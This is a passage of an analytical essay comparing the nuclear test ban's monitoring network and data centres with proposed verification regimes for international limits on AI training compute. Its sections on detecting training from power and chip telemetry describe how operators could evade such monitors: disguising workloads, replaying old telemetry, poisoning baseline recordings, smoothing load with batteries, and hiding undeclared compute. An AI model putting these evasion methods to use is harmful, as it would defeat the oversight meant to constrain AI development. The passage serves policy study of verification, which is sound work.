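Another way to prepare is to put the agreement into effect in stages. Scher and colleagues add such a plan to their draft treaty. The stages start from present conditions and build gradually to the full agreement.

The full agreement would need a working organisation from its first day. Training runs between 10^22 FLOP and the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP would be legal only with approval and monitoring, so someone would have to review applications and monitor the runs. Governments would also have to find existing chips, track new ones, and move any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. The test ban's signatories created the Preparatory Commission for much the same reason.

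The test ban began with distant sensors, and its inspections must wait until the treaty enters into force. The draft by Scher and colleagues reverses this order. Inspectors would first have continuing physical access to chips, because Scher and colleagues think reliable monitoring will probably require it. Meanwhile, governments would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips, which would later allow fewer inspections. A provisional body with only the powers of the test ban's provisional body in Vienna could help develop these mechanisms and collect voluntary reports, but it could not require anyone to admit the inspectors needed for early verification.

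The draft is also more vulnerable to delay than the test ban. Scher and colleagues warn that chips may spread, their supply chain may become less concentrated, and some advances in AI could make reliable monitoring impossible. The test ban has lost a great deal while waiting for ratification, but its basic verification method still works because underground explosions produce the same kind of seismic waves as they did in 1996.

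Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how limits on AI should end. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the compute used for training for five years. At the start, the parties would set up an organisation to work out when it would be safe to raise the cap. Its conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe social disruption, and the parties would then have to accept them. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

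Finke's model is the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. The governments that adopted it in 1985 did not yet know which limits they needed, so they committed to research and adopted binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke changes the order because AI develops much faster than ozone depletion did. The limits would apply from the start, and the decision on how to relax them would come later. His survey of past treaties covers nuclear, biological, naval and environmental agreements but leaves out the test ban treaty.

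The Preparatory Commission was created to prepare a verification system for a ban that had not yet taken effect. But Finke's organisation would start work under limits that already bind its members, and its main job would be to define when AI development is safe enough to speed up. The only real similarity is that both bodies do technical work before a later political decision.

The deadline gives governments a reason to finish, which the test ban lacks, but it also favors any government that wants the limits to end. Both the new conditions and an extension would need agreement, so under a unanimity rule one party could refuse both and wait for the cap to expire. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen subset of the parties might be enough, which would reduce this risk.

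Finke would also let a party withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He bases this figure on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement began to catch up, members would have time to respond before its new centre was ready. Members could therefore leave in less time than the organisation would need to complete most studies.

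### A body without inspection powers

None of the three proposals, Daley's, Finke's or the MIRI draft, borrows the provisional secretariat of the 1996 test-ban treaty. Daley does want a "jointly governed technical secretariat", which would receive records of chip use, compare them with lists of chips, and request access to a site when the evidence suggested a violation. But it would operate under an agreement that already bound both countries.

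Baker's advice to start with a limited system and extend it later is closer to what the Preparatory Commission does, though the Commission cannot fill the largest gap in its system, on-site inspection, by itself. It has trained inspectors and drafted procedures, but inspections cannot begin until nine more governments ratify the treaty.

The main objection to copying the test ban treaty's provisional body is that such a body can monitor from a distance and request information but cannot demand an on-site inspection. This weakness would be more serious for AI than for nuclear testing, because distant sensors cannot show what the chips in a data centre are doing. If a company or government refused to supply records, a provisional body might be able to report only that the building exists and how much power it uses.

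Defenders of such a body can reply that data alone deter cheating. A government that expects the world to know about a test within hours may decide that the test is not worth the diplomatic damage. The near-absence of tests this century is consistent with this argument.

The halt in nuclear testing is weaker evidence that the monitoring network deters tests than it looks. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996, all before the secretariat in Vienna had built the network. Fear of the network cannot explain why they stopped, although it may have helped keep them from starting again. North Korea kept testing after the network detected its first explosion, but it announces its tests, so its behavior is little guide to how a country that would be embarrassed to be caught would act. If a government has ever abandoned a secret test because of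 the network, it has had good reason not to say so.

Any deterrent effect must also be stronger for large tests than for small ones. A government planning a large explosion can be almost certain that the network will detect it. If the explosion is very small, the data may not be clear enough to disprove a denial, as in the dispute over Lop Nur.

Late detection is also a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear testing. A nuclear test can be useful to the state that carries it out even if everyone detects it, but one test does not produce an arsenal, whereas a training run produces a model that its owner can copy and use at once. Daley points out that if monitors discover a forbidden run only after the model is finished, their information comes too late to serve as a warning. He wants monitoring to continue throughout training, with a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity and penalties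 agreed in advance. A run that takes a hundred days leaves time for this, but only if the monitors receive data from the chips during the run.

A provisional AI body would therefore need consent to access such data. Companies that wanted to show they were complying could volunteer a data centre, as governments volunteered seismic stations, and the body could use it to test equipment and rehearse inspections. This would produce trained staff and tested methods, but little evidence about companies or governments that chose not to take part, which are the ones most likely to have something to hide.

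## A global monitoring network with an international data centre

The test ban's monitoring network detected North Korea's nuclear tests without the country's cooperation, because waves from the explosions reached stations abroad. In June 2026 three researchers proposed a similar network for AI. How much it could achieve depends largely on whether a banned training run also leaves signs that outsiders can measure.

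### Four kinds of sensor

When complete, the International Monitoring System will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The planned numbers below come from the treaty's Protocol, which CTBTO (2023) reprints, and the certified ones from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Type | What it measures | Planned | Certified at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Waves in the ground, reported continuously | 50 | 45 |
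| Auxiliary seismic | Waves in the ground, reported on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases in the air | 80 | 73 |
| Laboratories | Air samples from the radionuclide stations | 16 | 14 |

Seismic stations mainly cover underground explosions, and infrasound stations cover those in the atmosphere. Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough for the oceans because sound travels very far in water. These three technologies show where and when something released energy, and the radionuclide stations can provide proof that the source was nuclear. All 80 radionuclide stations will detect radioactive particles, and 40 will also measure gases such as xenon. Of the 40 gas systems, 32 were installed and 26 were certified by the end of 2025.

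The network depends on the consent of the countries that host its stations. Of the 89 host states, 50 had signed an agreement with the commission by the end of 2025, and 42 of those agreements were in force. The agreements exempt equipment from taxes and customs duties so that spare parts are not held up at customs. Stations constantly need such parts. In 2025 more than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support, some of it remote.

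### From the ground to the bulletin

On 3 September 2017, at 03:30 UTC, North Korea carried out its sixth and largest nuclear test beneath Mount Mantap. The seismic waves took 11 minutes to reach instruments in Norway, 7,360 kilometres away, according to *Summing up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* by the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR. The institute estimated the explosion's yield at about 250 kilotons.

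Primary seismic stations continuously send their readings to Vienna, either directly or through a national data centre. A dedicated communications network carries the data. Mayhew and Höfter note that the signatories also work on authenticating the data, so that nobody can alter a recording unnoticed.

Computers in Vienna first examine the data from each station separately. CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* explains that the software looks for disturbances and records the time, size and direction of each one. More than 100 detectable earthquakes occur on a typical day, so the software must then work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. It essentially searches for a place and a starting time from which waves would have reached each station when they did. The estimated distance then helps to determine the size of the event, because signals weaken as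 they travel.

The computers issue three lists of events, each more complete than the last. The first appears within an hour and relies on the primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations. The system then automatically requests recordings of those events from selected auxiliary stations. The second list, issued within four hours, adds these recordings and the slower infrasound signals. The third, issued within six hours, adds data that arrived late.

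The first automatic detection of North Korea's 2017 nuclear test used 36 seismic stations and put the magnitude at 5.8. A CTBTO (2017) statement on the day of the test gave an origin time of 03:30:06 and a position of 41.3 degrees north and 129.1 degrees east, in the area of the country's test site. Member states received the raw data immediately and the first automatic analysis about an hour later.

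Human analysts then review every event on the six-hour list and correct the software's mistakes, such as combining signals from two earthquakes into one event, splitting one event into two, or missing an event. Their review cuts the number of events that need further attention by about half and produces the daily Reviewed Event Bulletin. Between 2000 and 2024 these bulletins listed 815,005 events, according to Ali and Alamneh, or about 89 a day.

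The bulletin is due within 48 hours of the end of the day of the event. The bulletin for the 2017 test came out on 5 September. CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) reports that analysts had by then used 131 seismic stations, two hydroacoustic stations and one infrasound station. They raised their magnitude estimate to 6.1, which implies about twice as much ground movement as the first estimate. They also narrowed the location to 109 square kilometres, well below the 1,000 that the treaty allows for an on-site inspection.

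Earlier tests were harder to locate. The corresponding area was 880 square kilometres in 2006, 265 in 2009 and 181 in 2013, according to CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013). Locating the tests became easier partly because North Korea's explosions grew larger, and partly because the network grew, recording the 2006 test at 22 stations and the 2013 test at 96.

Next, the computers screen the bulletin for events that nature or ordinary human activity can explain. An earthquake occurs when two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces strong shear waves (S-waves) and weaker pressure waves (P-waves). An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so its P-waves are usually larger than its S-waves. Its surface waves are also weak compared with the waves it sends through the Earth's interior. Depth helps too, because many earthquakes start deeper than anyone can drill to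 place a bomb.

Villagrán, Mialle and Graham say that the screening criteria should rule out about 32% of the events in the bulletin as explosions. Another 35% are below magnitude 3.5, too small for the criteria to apply, and 19% lack enough data. The remaining 14% go through the full screening and still look like possible explosions. At the average rate since 2000, that would be about a dozen events a day. Most are presumably earthquakes or quarry blasts, and the treaty leaves it to governments to decide what each event was.

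The 2017 event had the characteristics of an explosion. Eight and a half minutes later, the system detected a second event at almost the same spot, two units of magnitude weaker, which analysts said was not an explosion. By the following April, the evidence suggested that the second event was the collapse of the cavity the bomb had left. But no station ever found radioactivity from the test, so the network never confirmed that the 2017 explosion, the largest it has recorded, was nuclear.

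### The Uppsala proposal

The idea of an AI version of this network comes from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, which studies nuclear disarmament. In April 2026 the centre brought together about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students for two days of work with its data on past treaties. One result was a proposal by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* It covers how inspectors should enforce an AI treaty if one exists, not whether governments will ever agree to one.

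Their dataset covers 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In some, the parties inspect each other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked what left it. Other treaties set up a new organisation with its own inspectors or give the work to an existing one.

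In treaties between two states, the parties carry out 95% of the mechanisms themselves, while in treaties among many states an institution carries out 47.4%. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say institutions do more in multilateral treaties because hundreds of mutual inspections would be very hard to coordinate, and because a government cannot easily dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as a rival's propaganda. They conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate.

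The numbers support this conclusion less firmly than they appear to. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues analysed the same 99 mechanisms, although they counted 31 agreements and the other team counted 33. Only 38 of the mechanisms belong to multilateral agreements, and in 53% of those 38 the parties inspect each other. So institutional inspection has plenty of precedents, but it has not been the usual choice even in agreements among many states. Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments begin with bilateral arrangements for overseeing AI laboratories while preparing an international inspectorate.

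Andersson Sundén and colleagues also find that institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Their examples are the IAEA's cameras and seals and the CTBTO's monitoring network. These differ greatly, because the IAEA's cameras stand inside plants that a government has opened to inspectors, while the CTBTO's seismic stations can work from abroad. The finding is evidence that institutions invest in permanent equipment, but not that an AI organisation could monitor from outside.

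The dataset contains ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means, all in bilateral treaties. The proposal calls a multilateral version "novel and helpful". It would certainly be helpful but not novel, because the test ban treaty already has a similar clause, which the MIRI draft cites.

The proposal takes its institutional model, especially the involvement of industry, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 100 inspectors and enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention from The Hague. It follows the CTBTO in making continuous monitoring the main activity and inspections a backstop. A Global AI Monitoring Network would collect power-grid data, records of semiconductor exports, patterns in the use of cloud services, and telemetry that operators provide voluntarily. Inspectors would visit sites after an anomaly, at a state's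 request, or routinely if a site was among the most important. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically.

This proposal explicitly borrows more of the test ban's system than any of the earlier proposals did. But it introduces the network in a single line and does not explain what would count as an anomaly, how the four kinds of data would fit together, or who would analyse them. Those steps make up most of the work in the test ban's system. Seismic readings from 36 stations are useful because software can test whether they all fit one explosion. It is much less clear how an analyst would combine a customs record from March with an electricity reading from June.

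Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge three problems with the comparison. First, the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is harder than testing for a substance. Second, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Third, AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, while the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention have stayed largely the same since 1997.

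### Where the data would come from

Power-grid data would reveal large new loads. Utilities and grid operators hold this data, and in many countries the state owns or closely regulates these companies, so an international body could not obtain the data against a government's wishes. Foreign intelligence services could make rough estimates from satellite images of substations and cooling equipment. A data centre that generates its own electricity might barely appear in grid records. Even complete records would not show what the electricity was used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that power consumption alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulations, molecular dynamics or financial modelling.

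Export records are especially useful because another country holds them. If a government imports 50,000 AI chips, the exporting country can report the sale without the buyer's permission. This makes export data the closest of the four to a seismic record made abroad. The records show how much computing capacity a country could have, but not how it uses that capacity. They also omit smuggled chips, chips that a country makes for itself, and resales by the first buyer. Following chips after delivery requires declarations and access, as in IAEA safeguards.

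Cloud companies know who rents their machines, how many they rent, and for how long. Their records could expose a customer who rents thousands of chips for months without an obvious reason. A company's own government could order it to share a foreign customer's records, and the customer's government would have no say. The records would not cover a developer that trains on its own hardware, and a customer could split a training run among several cloud companies so that no single one sees the whole.

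Voluntary telemetry, meaning readings from the chips themselves, would be by far the most informative stream. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings once a second from nine counters built into NVIDIA chips, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Across nine chip models and 1,404 runs, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training runs. When they disguised training in ways the classifier had not seen before, accuracy on the hardest cases fell to between 43% and 87%.

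However, the operator decides whether to send the telemetry and controls the software that reads the counters. An operator with something to hide can refuse to take part or replay old readings from permitted work.

An international body could therefore obtain export records, and some cloud records, without the suspected state's consent. These records would not reveal a training run on the state's own hardware, and the data streams that might reveal one come from inside the state.

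### The power needed for a banned run

Larger training runs are easier for an outsider to notice. Finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips if each performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the rate used in the earlier H100 example. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the cluster needs about 45 megawatts. That requires a large building with heavy cooling equipment and a high-capacity grid connection. On the same assumptions, the smallest data centres that Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find would draw about 14 megawatts, less than a third as much.

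A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, needs a hundredth of this: about 320 chips and 0.45 megawatts. A large supermarket can use that much power. A developer willing to wait a year would need only 80 chips and about 0.11 megawatts. Such a site would not stand out from ordinary commercial buildings in satellite images or grid records.

Remote monitoring could therefore help enforce a limit near 10^26 FLOP but would be almost useless near 10^24. A government that wants to enforce the lower limit has to find the chips another way, before someone assembles them into a hidden cluster.

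Even at 10^26, finding the building is enough to detect a run only if the building is suspicious. A developer could do the same run inside a known data centre that serves customers. On a campus that draws 500 megawatts, the run would use 9% of the power, which normal changes in demand could hide.

Training runs would also become harder to detect as chips became more efficient. A chip that performs four times as many operations per joule would cut the power needed for the 10^26-operation run from 45 megawatts to about 11. The test ban's network can also miss very small explosions, but adding and improving stations tends to reduce the size of explosion it can miss. With the same sensors, an AI network would miss larger training runs as chips improved.

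### Telling training from other work

Total power use reveals little about the kind of computation, but rapid changes in power use reveal much more. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. Several studies have measured this since.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single NVIDIA H200 chip for *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million samples per second while the chip trained or ran 17 open AI models and carried out 25 other workloads, including sitting idle. A classifier sorted each trace into training, inference (running a finished model) or non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models that were new to it.

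Training differs from inference in its power use mainly because only training includes an optimizer update, the step in which the chip changes the model's parameters. The update moves a lot of data but does relatively little arithmetic, so the power briefly drops.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, which reduced the training speed by 28% to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training in three of the four tests. In the remaining test, the disguise adjusted only a small set of added parameters and mixed those updates with inference, and the classifier caught it between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the drop in power raised this to at least 98%.

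The probe has to sit centimetres from the chip, so someone must enter the data centre to install and protect it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect it would probably need continuous on-site monitoring. Their work shows that an inspector who already has access can learn a great deal without reading any software, but it does not give anyone outside the data centre a way to observe the chips.

Another method needs no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded what permitted work looks like on one H200 and flagged anything that differed. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a day-long test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

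The method depends on the operator being honest during the initial recording. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the recording, the system may learn to treat training as normal. Kimpson used 340 windows to set the alarm level. Adding 18 windows of training to these hid one form of training completely, and the system gave no sign that anything was wrong.

A meter on the cable that supplies a whole building would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea on simulated data. When thousands of chips train one model, they compute together, pause to exchange results, and repeat the cycle about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls at the same rate. Inference has no steady rhythm because requests arrive at random.

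The rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips heat up or network links slow down, so Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. Their program divides five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second frames and calculates how strongly the power varies at each frequency in each frame. It then looks for a strong signal whose frequency changes only gradually from one frame to the next. With the alarm level set to give false alarms in 1% of cases, the program detected at least 96% of the training runs that operators did not try to hide.

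The best disguise tested was to vary the amount of work in each cycle, which hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, however, a monitor still caught 87% of these runs. In a small experiment, the disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same model quality by 93%. If that held at full scale, the 45-megawatt cluster would have to grow to about 87 megawatts to finish on time, which would make it easier to find by other means.

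These results do not apply to the power-grid data in the Uppsala proposal. The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A utility's billing records might average power use over 15 minutes, which would erase the rhythm. Someone would have to install a special meter at the site, with the host government's permission. The operator could also put batteries between the meter and the chips to smooth out the load, and might have a legitimate reason to, because grid operators dislike rapid swings. Inspectors would then need a meter closer to the chips. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre.

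### A banned act that resembles permitted work

The test ban covers every nuclear explosion, so its monitors never have to distinguish legal explosions from illegal ones. They only have to determine whether an explosion took place and whether it was nuclear. For example, when xenon reached Japan after North Korea's 2013 test, CTBTO (2013) said its experts were still ruling out other sources, such as a nuclear reactor.

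Under the proposed AI agreements, companies could still run existing models, and could often train small ones or adapt old ones. A forbidden training run would involve the same kind of calculation as this lawful training, but would be illegal because of its total size or the lack of a permit. Even a perfect detector of training would therefore flag lawful work, and inspectors would need to know how much computation each run had used.

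Power measurements are poor at answering that question. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work an operator could fit under a power reading that looks honest. The energy cost of an operation is not fixed. It depends on the number format, the values that the chip multiplies, the place where it stores them, and its voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can do the declared work cheaply and spend the energy saved on undeclared work. In simplified form, the limit is

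hidden operations ≤ (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) × declared operations ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation,

plus a smaller amount from energy saved on cooling and other overheads. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Take an invented case in which an operation may cost anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 units of energy. Inspectors have to accept a reading of 1.2 units per declared operation. An operator who gets by on 0.8 has 0.4 units to spare for each one, enough to hide half as many operations again.

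Measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips gave a worst case in which hidden work could equal 116% of the machine's full-speed capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. It assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheater at once, which may be impossible in practice, but a schedule that Kimpson and colleagues actually ran hid 41%. A verifier could bring the limit down to 5.9%, but would need far more access than a meter reading provides, including the ability to repeat the declared work under the same operating conditions.

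False alarms would also be harder to resolve than they are for earthquakes. In the day-long test of the building meter, Kimpson and colleagues aimed for a false alarm at no more than one in a thousand innocent sites. A network that monitored a thousand data centres and restarted the test each morning could expect about one false alarm a day. Analysts in Vienna handle many more doubtful events than that, but they can compare records from other stations or check how deep an event was. A data centre has only one meter and one operator. Some lawful work, such as processing large batches of requests offline, may have the same rhythm as training, and more data from the same meter might never distinguish the two.

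## National data centres: who receives the data and who judges it

The test ban treaty leaves governments to decide whether an ambiguous event was a nuclear test. The international centre in Vienna sends them all the same data and analysis, and each can have its own specialists judge the evidence. Governments would find it hard to share AI monitoring data this widely, because records that show how a company uses its chips can also reveal commercial and military secrets.

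### Shared data, national judgement

The treaty's Protocol leaves "final judgements" about the nature of any event to the member states. The International Data Centre may calculate where an event took place and how well it fits the criteria for an earthquake, but it may not declare that a state has tested a weapon. The centre must give every member equal and timely access to all the data it stores, including the raw recordings.

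The standard bulletins are free, and member states can ask the centre in Vienna for further services. It will carry out a special study to improve its estimates for a particular event, and it will automatically apply a state's own screening criteria to every bulletin. A government worried about a neighbour's old test site could, for example, have the centre flag every event above magnitude 3 within 100 kilometres of the site. A state can also have the centre install software that the state's own scientists wrote.

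Experts at the international data centre in Vienna will also help a state identify the source of an event, using the network's recordings and any data the state supplies. The result counts as that state's own product, but every other member may see it, so a government cannot use the centre's experts to build a case in private.

Each member must name a National Authority to deal with the CTBTO. A national data centre is optional, and the CTBTO's *International Data Centre* says only that the organisation encourages states to set one up. The centre's staff log in to the systems in Vienna through a secure account and study whatever concerns their government. The CTBTO's *National Data Centre Capacity Building*, an account of a 2012 training course, describes these centres as the bodies competent to advise governments on verifying the treaty. Belgium founded its centre only in 2019. According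 to the Belgian Foreign Ministry, such centres bring together scientists from several fields.

### Why negotiators wanted equal access

According to the Acronym Institute, a British group that followed the negotiations, one of the main disputes over verification was how much analysis the data centre should supply. Another was whether states could also rely on national technical means, which are their own satellites and other intelligence tools. The two disputes were closely connected because few countries had good tools of their own.

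The United States, Russia and many European states wanted to use these tools alongside the international network. A government planning a secret test could work out how well the network would detect it and design the explosion accordingly, but it could not do this for a rival's secret sensors.

China and Pakistan wanted to exclude national technical means, partly because most members would never see the information and partly because the treaty might legitimise spying. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, contrasted the "relatively objective and just" network with tools that a few states controlled. Pakistan's foreign minister warned that such information could be selective and unreliable. Both countries asked for the network to have its own satellites, but most governments were unwilling to pay for them.

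Several delegations looked for a compromise. Australia proposed giving all members access to other relevant technical data, and South Africa wanted the new organisation to evaluate national intelligence objectively. The United States rejected the compromises and called the issue a "treaty breaker". Its military and intelligence agencies had hinted that, unless they could use their own tools, they would not certify to the Senate that the treaty was verifiable.

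The treaty's final text lets states use national technical means in ways consistent with international law, a condition Russia understood to exclude espionage. The Acronym Institute expected data from the monitoring network to persuade the Executive Council more easily than data from national means, since more members would regard the network's data as objective. Equal access to the network's data therefore limits the advantage of states with strong intelligence services but does not remove it.

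Leaving the verdict to governments probably suited both the United States and China. The United States would never have to accept an international finding that contradicted its own intelligence, and China would not face an accusation from an international body as well as one from the United States. The arrangement also protects the treaty's secretariat in Vienna, which relies on stations owned by member states and might lose data if it accused those states of cheating.

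### What small states gain

Equal access lets a small state check a powerful state's accusation for itself. In the dispute over Lop Nur, for example, any signatory with a trained seismologist can examine the network's recordings from the day in question instead of choosing which government to believe.

A country's ability to judge the data itself would matter most when the Executive Council voted on an on-site inspection, which needs the approval of 30 of the council's 51 members. North America and Western Europe have ten seats, and Eastern Europe has seven. Even if all 17 voted in favour, they would need 13 more votes from Africa, Latin America, Asia, the Middle East and the Pacific. Governments there could judge the evidence themselves only if they had people who could interpret it.

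Many states started with no experts who could analyse the data. A CTBTO programme supplies accounts, computer systems and training, especially to the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. The 2012 training course brought 25 experts to Vienna for two weeks, most of them from Africa. The secretariat also distributes a software package, NDC-in-a-Box, so that national analysts can produce results comparable to its own.

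A national centre that uses Vienna's data, software and training is only partly independent. It can catch a mistake or a misleading claim, but it will usually reach the same result as Vienna. A state with its own satellites and extra seismic stations has a separate source of evidence.

National centres can also be useful beyond detecting nuclear tests. In *Enhancing the Role of National Data Centres in CTBT Verification*, Chaari (2025) lists scientific research and disaster management among their other uses, and the Belgian ministry mentions tsunami warnings. These uses give a government a reason to keep paying its analysts in years when no one suspects a test. Readings from AI chips have no obvious public use of this kind, so a small state might struggle to justify a permanent staff to study them.

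### What a host state takes on

The secretariat has authority over the network, but host states own and operate the stations. Under the CTBTO Protocol, a host must let the secretariat's staff in to check the equipment and communication links, and must change any equipment or procedures that do not meet the agreed requirements.

The organisation pays to build and run most types of station. For the auxiliary seismic stations, many of which existed before the treaty, it covers upgrades and the cost of sending and authenticating data, while the host pays for ordinary operation. A host that builds or upgrades a station at its own expense can recover the money through a reduction of up to half its annual membership dues. For example, a state that owed $1 million a year and spent $1.5 million on a new station could pay half its usual dues for three years.

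Hosting stations can also give a state influence. Each region fills at least a third of its Executive Council seats with states chosen for their nuclear capabilities and other criteria, which may include how many stations they host. Australia, which now hosts the third-largest number of stations, asked during the negotiations that states with the most stations get priority.

### Who would see the data under the MIRI draft

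The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China a role that no state has under the test ban treaty. Before a medium-sized training run, a government would have to submit all the training code and data to a new agency, the Coalition Technical Body. US and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run in writing at the site. The agency would then share information about the run with the United States and China, the only recipients the clause names, to support their separate verification efforts.

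Other members would receive less information under the draft, but they would not be shut out completely. The agency would collect declarations and act as a central point for sharing information, and every member would have a representative in the division that decides which AI research to restrict. The Executive Council, which would start with only the United States and China, could invite other governments to its discussions and give them the sensitive information they needed to take part. But they would need an invitation, whereas every party to the test ban treaty has a right to the data. Only Council members would fund the regular budget.

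Scher and colleagues want each of the two powers to be able to confirm for itself that the other is complying, with as little loss of independence as possible. There is also a strong security reason to limit who receives the data. Unlike an earthquake recording, which does not help anyone build a bomb, the complete code and data for training an AI model could help another country train one. Sending them to every member could spread the technology the agreement is meant to control.

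Other governments could still take some confidence from the rivalry. If Washington and Beijing each have reason to expose the other's cheating, a run that both approve is probably within the rules. This reasoning fails when both want the same exception. The agency could allow runs above the normal limit for activities it considered safe, unless either power vetoed them, and other members might have to trust that judgement.

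The draft does not borrow this arrangement from the test ban treaty. Both have a central body that passes information to governments, but the draft would favour two governments, while the treaty treats all its members equally.

The draft's clause on national technical means is closer to the test ban treaty, which it cites as a precedent. Both texts forbid interference with such means and require members to use them consistently with international law. However, the draft also bans deliberate concealment, as the 1972 treaty on missile defences does. The test ban treaty has no such ban and expressly protects sensitive sites unrelated to nuclear testing. The draft lists cyber and signals intelligence among the permitted means. Russia, at least, understood similar words about international law in 1996 to rule out espionage, so negotiators would have to settle which kinds of hacking or interception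 the clause allowed.

The MIRI draft treats the members' own intelligence as a key source of information. China objected in 1996 that most countries could not see such intelligence. Under the draft, China would be one of the two best-informed members, and other countries would have reason to raise the same objection.

### Australia as a verifier

The Lowy Institute's September 2026 article *AI needs trust* argues for giving countries without leading AI companies a larger role in verification. A country with such companies might judge them leniently or use inspections to steal a rival's methods. Australia has no AI developers near the frontier, so it would have less to gain from either.

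The article also cites Australia's record on the test ban. In 1996 the negotiations worked by consensus, so one state could block the text indefinitely. Australia took the draft directly to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. Australia now hosts 21 of the monitoring network's facilities, which cover the Indian Ocean, the Southern Ocean, the approaches from the Pacific and part of Antarctica, where few other countries could host stations.

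For AI, the article proposes that two Australian bodies plan a research programme. One is the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, which oversees the country's nuclear and chemical treaty obligations and researches verification methods. The other is the AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in December 2025 with A$29.9 million over four years. Neither is currently responsible for verifying AI agreements. Researchers would test methods such as power monitoring in working data centres. Australia has 160 of these, and 90 more are in development.

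The proposal explicitly borrows from the test ban treaty, but what it borrows is mainly a political role. The proposed programme would also give Australia something like a national data centre for AI, with specialists who could examine evidence for its government, although the article does not make that comparison.

An Australian seismic station can record an explosion in another country, but a meter in an Australian data centre shows only what happens in that building. Experiments there could produce better instruments and trained people. Australia could supply direct evidence about work on its own soil, including work by foreign companies, but not about what American or Chinese companies were doing at home.

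According to the article, Australia's alliance with the United States makes it unlikely that Beijing and Washington would trust it equally, but it could still be a credible contributor to a multilateral body. The alliance is a serious handicap for an inspector because the two countries share intelligence, and China would have to worry that anything Australians saw might reach Washington. The Australian government's agreement with Anthropic on joint safety evaluations, which the article presents as a strength, could add to that suspicion. Countries with ties to both powers, or to neither, might be easier for China to accept, though they might lack Australia's experience.

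Australia rescued the text of the treaty in 1996 but could not make the nuclear-armed states ratify it, which also shows both the influence and the limits of a country in its position.

### Daley's case for limiting what monitors learn

Daley explains why monitoring could make an AI agreement harder to reach even as the technology improves. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare their large training runs and let monitors follow them, with no limit on what either side may build. Each would get warning of what the other is doing, so neither would have to prepare for a surprise.

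National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. The joint secretariat would receive only a narrow set of these records, and any site visit would follow managed-access rules, which protect unrelated secrets.

Such a bargain makes sense only if both governments expect the race to continue. If the leading country believes that a large enough lead would be permanent, it has little reason to warn the country behind it. Daley assumes that the two sides share an interest, and draws on earlier arms control research for three warnings about what could still go wrong.

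The evidence a monitor needs often reveals secrets too. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this makes arms control rare, because access that reassures a rival can also show it where to strike in a later war. The danger varies with the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos, which satellites can see and which have no civilian use, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter might produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

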